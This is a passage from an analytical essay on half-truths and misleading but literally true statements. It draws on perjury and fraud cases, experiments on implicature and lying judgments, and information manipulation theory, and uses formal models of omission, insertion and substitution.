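| Did he have a Swiss account? | p | He refuses to answer | Nothing, because this isn't a complete reply |

In the first row, the hearer widens the lawyer's question to make sense of the reply. This is the repair's weak point, because the result depends on which question we think she had in mind.

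López shows how much this can matter with a witness who knows a robber but hasn't said so. Suppose she answers "no" or "nothing" to each of these questions:

1. Do you know the robber?
2. Is there anything else you can say about the robber?
3. What else can you say about the robbery?
4. Is there anything else about this case that you'd like to tell us?

Her answer to the first question is a plain lie. She could argue that her answer to the last is true, since she didn't want to tell them that she knew him. López suspects that most people would count the second answer as perjury but hesitate over the third. The formal rule gives a yes or no for each question, while people's judgments probably change gradually.

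### Whether a misleading answer should be perjury

In Bronston v. United States, the Supreme Court held that the federal perjury statute applies to a witness who states something they don't believe, but not to one who only implies it by stating something true. The lawyer could have dealt with Bronston's answer by asking one more question. The Court also didn't want juries guessing whether an unresponsive answer was meant to mislead, since honest witnesses under pressure often misunderstand questions.

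In *Perjury by Omission*, Robbins (2019) objects that this rule lets sophisticated witnesses avoid telling the truth and requires questioners to be mind readers. He proposes a new statute that would punish false, misleading or incomplete testimony with up to five years in prison if the witness gave it knowingly and meant to obstruct the search for the truth.

López replies that existing law already covers some of the cases that worry Robbins. In a footnote to *Bronston*, the Court discussed a witness who is asked how many times he entered a shop and says five when he knows that it was fifty. The Court doubted that this answer is even "technically true", because the question was about the number. Unlike Bronston's reply, the answer also contains nothing to alert the questioner.

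López's other objection is that an omission is much harder to prosecute than a falsehood. Imagine a witness who says that a sculpture was smashed but doesn't mention the hammer lying in the same room. To convict her under the proposed statute, the prosecution would have to establish four things:

- The hammer mattered to the case.
- She knew that it did.
- She left it out on purpose.
- She did so to affect the outcome, and not, for example, because she was afraid of someone and thought the police had enough evidence anyway.

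An experiment by Izabela Skoczeń, which López describes, gives some reason to doubt Robbins's trust in juries to work out what a witness intended. Participants read that an accountant had said, "Some of the invoices are unpaid." About two-thirds thought he meant that some but not all were unpaid (66% when he was talking to his boss, 69% in court). They then learned that all the invoices were unpaid, and rated how far he had lied on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had understood him to mean "not all" gave an average of 5.3, and the others gave between 3.7 and 4.0. Jurors could therefore disagree about what a witness had suggested before they considered why he suggested it.

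In another version, the accountant stood to gain if people thought that some invoices had been paid. Participants were more suspicious, and those who didn't draw the inference themselves now gave him a lie rating of 4.5. López worries that a witness with a motive could go to prison for an implicature they never intended. The experiment only partly supports this worry, because 65% of participants thought the accountant wanted to suggest "not all", about the same share as before. The motive therefore affected how harshly they judged him more than what they thought he meant.

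The Supreme Court returned to the difference between false and misleading statements in *Thompson v. United States* (2025). Patrick Thompson had borrowed $110,000 from a bank, and later another $109,000. After the bank failed, he disputed the amount on his bill and said that he had borrowed $110,000. The lower courts upheld his conviction for making a false statement because they held that misleading statements count too. The Supreme Court disagreed. A surgeon who tells a patient "I've done a hundred of these surgeries" when 99 of the earlier patients died has made a misleading but true statement. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to consider whether a reasonable jury could find that Thompson's statements were false.

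The justices also agreed that context helps determine whether a statement is false. Thompson conceded that his statement would have been false if someone had asked him whether he had borrowed $269,000. Justice Alito, in a separate opinion, gave the example of a girl who has eaten all twelve cookies. Her mother asks whether she ate them all, and the girl says, "I ate three." She did eat three, but in context she is claiming that she ate only three, which is false.

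We can represent this by splitting the report into what the speaker states in context and what he merely suggests. We use only the stated part to decide whether he lied, but both parts to decide whether he misled the hearer. "Exactly three" is part of what the girl stated in context, while Bronston only suggested that he had never had a personal account.

But we still need to decide where each proposition belongs, and people don't treat all implicatures alike. In a study by Benjamin Weissman and Marina Terkourafi that López reports, someone who ate five of a roommate's cupcakes and admitted to three was rated 6.5 out of 7 for lying, slightly above the 6.18 for outright false statements. Someone who said "some" co-workers got drunk, when all of them had, was rated only 3.1. Both speakers understated the truth, so a general rule about understatement would misclassify one of them.

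### What a sentence takes for granted

A man with no children begs for money by saying, "All my children need medical attention." In standard logic, a statement about all members of an empty group is true, so he has said nothing false. His statement doesn't imply that he has children, so a hearer who drew only valid conclusions wouldn't think he had any, but a real hearer would.

The beggar's sentence presupposes that he has children, meaning that it takes this for granted instead of asserting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case, from Chisholm and Feehan, to illustrate the view that a sentence with a false presupposition is neither true nor false. On that view, if the beggar believes his sentence is neither, he isn't lying, even though he is trying to deceive.

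A speaker can also presuppose something without making a statement. If the car seller asks, "Shall I put the mechanic's guarantee in your name?", he has only asked a question, so R is empty. Yet the buyer will conclude that there is a guarantee, just as if the seller had added that falsehood to his report.

We can repair the model by listing the presuppositions of each sentence, including questions and requests, and adding them to what the speaker suggests. The seller's question then adds g, the proposition that a mechanic has guaranteed the engine. We can test for a presupposition by negating the sentence and checking whether it still suggests the same thing. For example, "Not all my children need medical attention" still suggests that the man has children.

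This gives the modeller more work, because speakers presuppose a great many things and someone has to identify them. Most are harmless because the hearer already believes them. The modeller also has to decide whether the hearer would accept a new one without comment. The buyer might well ask, "What guarantee?", and the seller would then have to lie outright or give up the attempt.

### Order and emphasis

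{b, d} and {d, b} are the same set, but the order of statements can affect what a hearer concludes. "The car went to the repair shop and drove well in the cold" suggests that the repair worked. "The car drove well in the cold and went to the repair shop" suggests that the cold did some damage. The two sentences are logically equivalent. If the buyer infers which event came first, we can add that as another proposition that the seller suggested.

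Order can also affect how much people believe. Barchetti and colleagues (2022), in *The Half-Truth Effect and Its Implications for Sustainability*, presented people with pairs of unrelated claims, worded as if one led to the other. When the opening claim was true, people tended to believe the whole statement, even if the second claim was false. When the opening claim was false, they were less likely to believe it. (Half of such a statement is literally false, so it isn't a half-truth in the sense used here.)

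This doesn't quite show that order alone changes the effect of the same propositions, because "A, and therefore B" makes a different causal claim from "B, and therefore A". But if opening with a truth does make people less critical of what follows, someone who wants to insert a falsehood should put a truth before it.

A Bayesian hearer who takes two statements at face value ends up with the same probabilities whichever comes first, because she rules out the same worlds. To model an effect of order, we need to treat the report as a sequence and let the hearer's beliefs change in a way that depends on it. The plausibility models can do this. Charles, the pollster, started with the order Democrat, no vote, Republican, although Mary will in fact vote Republican. Suppose he hears two true reports from sources he barely trusts, so that each time he moves only the most plausible world that fits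 the report to the top:

| What Charles hears | His order after the first report | His order after the second | What he ends up believing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She won't vote Democrat", then "She will vote" | No vote, Democrat, Republican | Democrat, no vote, Republican | She will vote Democrat. |
| "She will vote", then "She won't vote Democrat" | Democrat, no vote, Republican | No vote, Democrat, Republican | She won't vote. |

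The same two truths mislead him in different ways. If he had been certain of both reports, he would have reached the truth in either order.

This rule gives the most recent report the greatest influence, but Barchetti and colleagues found that the opening claim matters more. A better model of their participants would let the hearer's trust rise or fall with each claim. We would then need experiments to measure how much trust changes, and the result might be different for another audience.

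Emphasis can change what a listener concludes from a statement. If the seller says that the *front* tyres are worn, he seems to be answering the question of which tyres are worn, so the buyer may conclude that the rear ones are fine. If he stresses *worn* instead, he seems to be describing the condition of the front tyres, and she has less reason to conclude anything about the rear ones. We can model this with the question under discussion, but a written transcript may not show which word he stressed.

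The other effect is on what the hearer notices. Suppose the seller hands over a forty-page file that mentions the cold start on the first page and the repairs on the last. Both facts are in R, so he has omitted neither. But if only one buyer in ten reads to the end, the other nine have in effect received R = {b}, and those who use the default rule about cold starts will wrongly conclude that there have been no repairs. We can model this by giving each proposition a probability that the hearer takes it in, and averaging over the reports she might effectively receive. A fact in small print then counts as mostly omitted. To estimate these probabilities, we need to know how people read such files.

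### Vague and ambiguous words

We have to know which proposition the speaker stated before we can put it in R. Suppose the car was last in the shop three weeks ago, and the seller says it has had no recent engine trouble. If "recent" means in the past two weeks, he has said something true and omitted the repairs. If it means in the past two months, he has replaced the truth with a falsehood.

We can list every reasonable reading of the seller's statement and make a separate report for each, instead of choosing one. If the statement is false on every reading, he has stated a falsehood. If it is true on every reading, he has told the truth, though he may still have misled the buyer. If it is true on some readings and false on others, the model does not determine whether he told the truth, which seems right for a borderline case.

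Checking every reading of a vague report can quickly become unmanageable. Five vague words with four readings each give 4⁵ = 1,024 versions of one report. The limits of a "reasonable" reading are also vague. We can avoid some of this work by checking only readings that would change what the buyer concludes about the engine.

Egré and Icard, in their work on lying and vagueness, point out that vague language can help a speaker avoid saying something false when unsure of the facts, or hide the facts when they are known. A seller who was told that the car had its last repair "some time this winter" is being accurate if he repeats that phrase, but a seller who uses it when he has the bill is withholding the date. The second seller is similar to a reporter who merges two categories, except that the hearer can't tell exactly which possibilities a vague phrase covers.

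A speaker who uses an ambiguous word may later claim a meaning that nobody else had in mind. In another case that López discusses, a lawyer asked Terrance Eddy whether he had submitted a medical school diploma and an official transcript when he applied to join the Navy as a doctor. Eddy said no. He had submitted both, but they were forgeries, and he argued that forged documents aren't official. An appeals court accepted that his answer was literally true. López thinks the court should have upheld the perjury charge, because the context made clear that the question was about documents he had presented as genuine.

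The same appeals court took a different approach in DeZarn's case. A questioner asked him whether a 1991 "Preakness Party" had been a political fundraising event. DeZarn said, "Absolutely not." The party had taken place in 1990, and it did involve fundraising. A different gathering was held in 1991, with no fundraising. The court upheld his conviction, holding that a jury may convict a witness who knew what the question meant and knowingly gave an untruthful answer.

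The rule in DeZarn's case suggests that when we ask whether someone lied, we should use the reading he expected the hearer to adopt. DeZarn's answer was false on that reading, and so was Eddy's if he knew what the lawyer meant. We can then apply the usual definition of lying, but we need evidence about what the speaker expected, which may be as hard to get as evidence about his intentions. An agreed definition makes it easier to tell which reading he expected. When lawyers in the Paula Jones case asked Bill Clinton whether he had had sexual relations with Monica Lewinsky, they had supplied their own definition of the term. López therefore doesn't see how Clinton's answer could count as misleading in a legal context, although people who heard only the answer would have understood it differently.

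### The duty to speak

A dermatologist examines a patient's back, sees a mole that looks cancerous and says nothing. Another dermatologist sees a similar mole on a stranger at the beach and also says nothing. The two dermatologists have the same record, the same empty report and the same belief about the mole. They may even have the same intention, if each would rather the person with the mole didn't find out. But only the patient is likely to conclude from the silence that the mole is harmless.

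The difference is that the patient's doctor has a duty to mention it, and the patient relies on this. We can add a default rule to the hearer's reasoning that if the speaker would know about a problem and ought to mention it, but hasn't, then there is no problem. The patient applies this rule, but the stranger has no reason to, because they don't expect anything from the person on the next towel. So the duty helps us predict what the hearer will believe, as well as judge the speaker.

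The model doesn't specify who has such duties, and even when the duty is clear, breaching it by staying silent isn't necessarily deceptive. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), investors accused a company of concealing how a new regulation would affect one of its subsidiaries. The Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under a particular securities rule just because a company failed to disclose something it was required to disclose. The omission must make something the company did say misleading. Justice Sotomayor's comparison, quoted by SCOTUSblog, is with a child who has eaten a whole cake. Not telling his parents is a pure omission, while telling them he had dessert is a half-truth.

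Who controls the conversation also matters. In *Bronston*, the Supreme Court noted that fraud law goes further than perjury law in punishing people who create false impressions with selected truths. A fraudster generally chooses and arranges his own statements, while in court the lawyers and the judge largely decide what a witness may talk about. The car seller is more like the fraudster, because he can bring up the repairs whenever he likes.

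Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, combine a logic of speech acts with three kinds of ethical theory. Their main example is a version of *The Wall* in which Ibbieta tells two lies about where Gris is hiding. He first says Madrid, and later says the cemetery, where Gris actually is. The program has one list of what Ibbieta believes and another of what is true, along with rules about what the guards will do. For example, if they find a lie credible, they go and look, and if they find Gris, they kill him. It then judges Ibbieta's choices:

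| Ethical theory | Saying "Madrid" | Saying "the cemetery" |
|---|---|---|
| Lying and enabling a killing are always wrong. | Wrong | Wrong |
| Lying is wrong unless the hearer doesn't deserve the truth. | Permissible | Permissible |
| Lying is wrong unless the speaker expects honesty to have worse results. | Permissible | Permissible |
| The right choice has the best expected results. | Permissible if he then tries to escape | Wrong |
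| The right choice has the best actual results. | Permissible | Wrong |

Ibbieta expects the guards to punish him if they find the cemetery empty, but he thinks naming Madrid will give him a chance to escape while they are away. Naming Madrid is therefore the only plan he expects to harm nobody. Both exceptions that permit lying apply here, but one can apply without the other. If the questioner is a friend who has a private motive to kill Gris but isn't a murderer by nature, the program no longer permits the lie on the grounds that the hearer doesn't deserve the truth, but still permits it on the grounds that honesty would be worse. Icard and colleagues get this result by changing facts in the program but not its rules.

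The program is less useful for the two dermatologists. Ibbieta can choose to stay silent, but only an assertion can count as honest or dishonest, so silence can be wrong only because of its consequences. We could add a rule that a speaker does wrong if he owes the hearer a truth, believes it and doesn't communicate it, but we would then have to list which truths each speaker owes to whom. The program also doesn't represent an intention to deceive, and it represents the hearer mainly through what the guards find credible and what they do. Even with the extra rule, it could therefore represent that the patient's doctor had broken a duty, but not that the patient had formed a false belief.

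### How much everyday deception the three operations cover

Steven McCornack, a communication researcher, began collecting data on deceptive messages in 1987. Earlier researchers had usually told participants either to lie or to tell the truth. McCornack instead described situations in which other students had lied, and asked participants what they would say. He had planned to sort the answers into true and false, but most mixed the two in complicated ways.

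In 1992, he published information manipulation theory, which classifies deceptive messages by the Gricean maxims that the speaker secretly violates. The buyer's question about engine trouble gives an example of each:

| What the speaker manipulates | What the car seller could say | How the set model represents it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | "It drove well in the cold yesterday." | An omission |
| Quality | "It's never been in the shop." | A substitution |
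| Relation | "Have you seen how much room there is in the boot?" | An omission, but without the change of subject |
| Manner | "It's had about what you'd expect for a car like this." | Unclear, because we don't know which proposition to put in R |

Omission, insertion and substitution therefore cover two of the four kinds well, and part of a third. (The seller's remark about the cold start also depends on Relation, since it doesn't directly answer the question.) How much everyday deception they cover depends on how common each kind is. In a later version of the theory, McCornack and colleagues (2014) hold that people most often deceive by leaving out the awkward information. If so, the set model can at least detect what is missing in most cases, provided we know the record. The hearer usually doesn't, which is why McCornack expects people to be bad at noticing such omissions.

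Deception of this kind may be very common. In a study by Turner, Edgley and Olmstead (1975), people recorded an important conversation and then classified 61.5% of their own remarks as not completely honest. That figure includes exaggerations, half-truths, secrets and changes of subject as well as lies, and it depends on people's judgments of their own honesty.

People find some of the four kinds more deceptive than others. In experiments by McCornack and Timothy Levine, violating any of the maxims made a message seem more deceptive, but falsehoods had the greatest effect. In a later study in Hong Kong, participants judged false and irrelevant messages to be deceptive, but not incomplete or unclear ones. A model that counts every relevant omission as deceptive might therefore match one audience's judgments better than another's.

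Scott Jacobs and his colleagues criticised McCornack's theory in 1996 for listing ways to manipulate information without explaining how the hearer arrives at a false implicature. The same criticism applies to the three set operations on their own.

The 2014 version also challenges how the formal definitions treat intention. According to that version, people put messages together as they speak, and may decide to deceive only when they are about to reach something awkward. The car seller might mention the cold start innocently, notice how pleased the buyer looks, and only then decide not to mention the repairs. When he spoke, he didn't yet intend her to draw a false conclusion, so his remark wasn't a half-truth. He began withholding information about the repairs a moment later. We can model this by giving him a separate set of intentions after each sentence, but we would need evidence of when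 he changed his mind, and he may not remember that himself.
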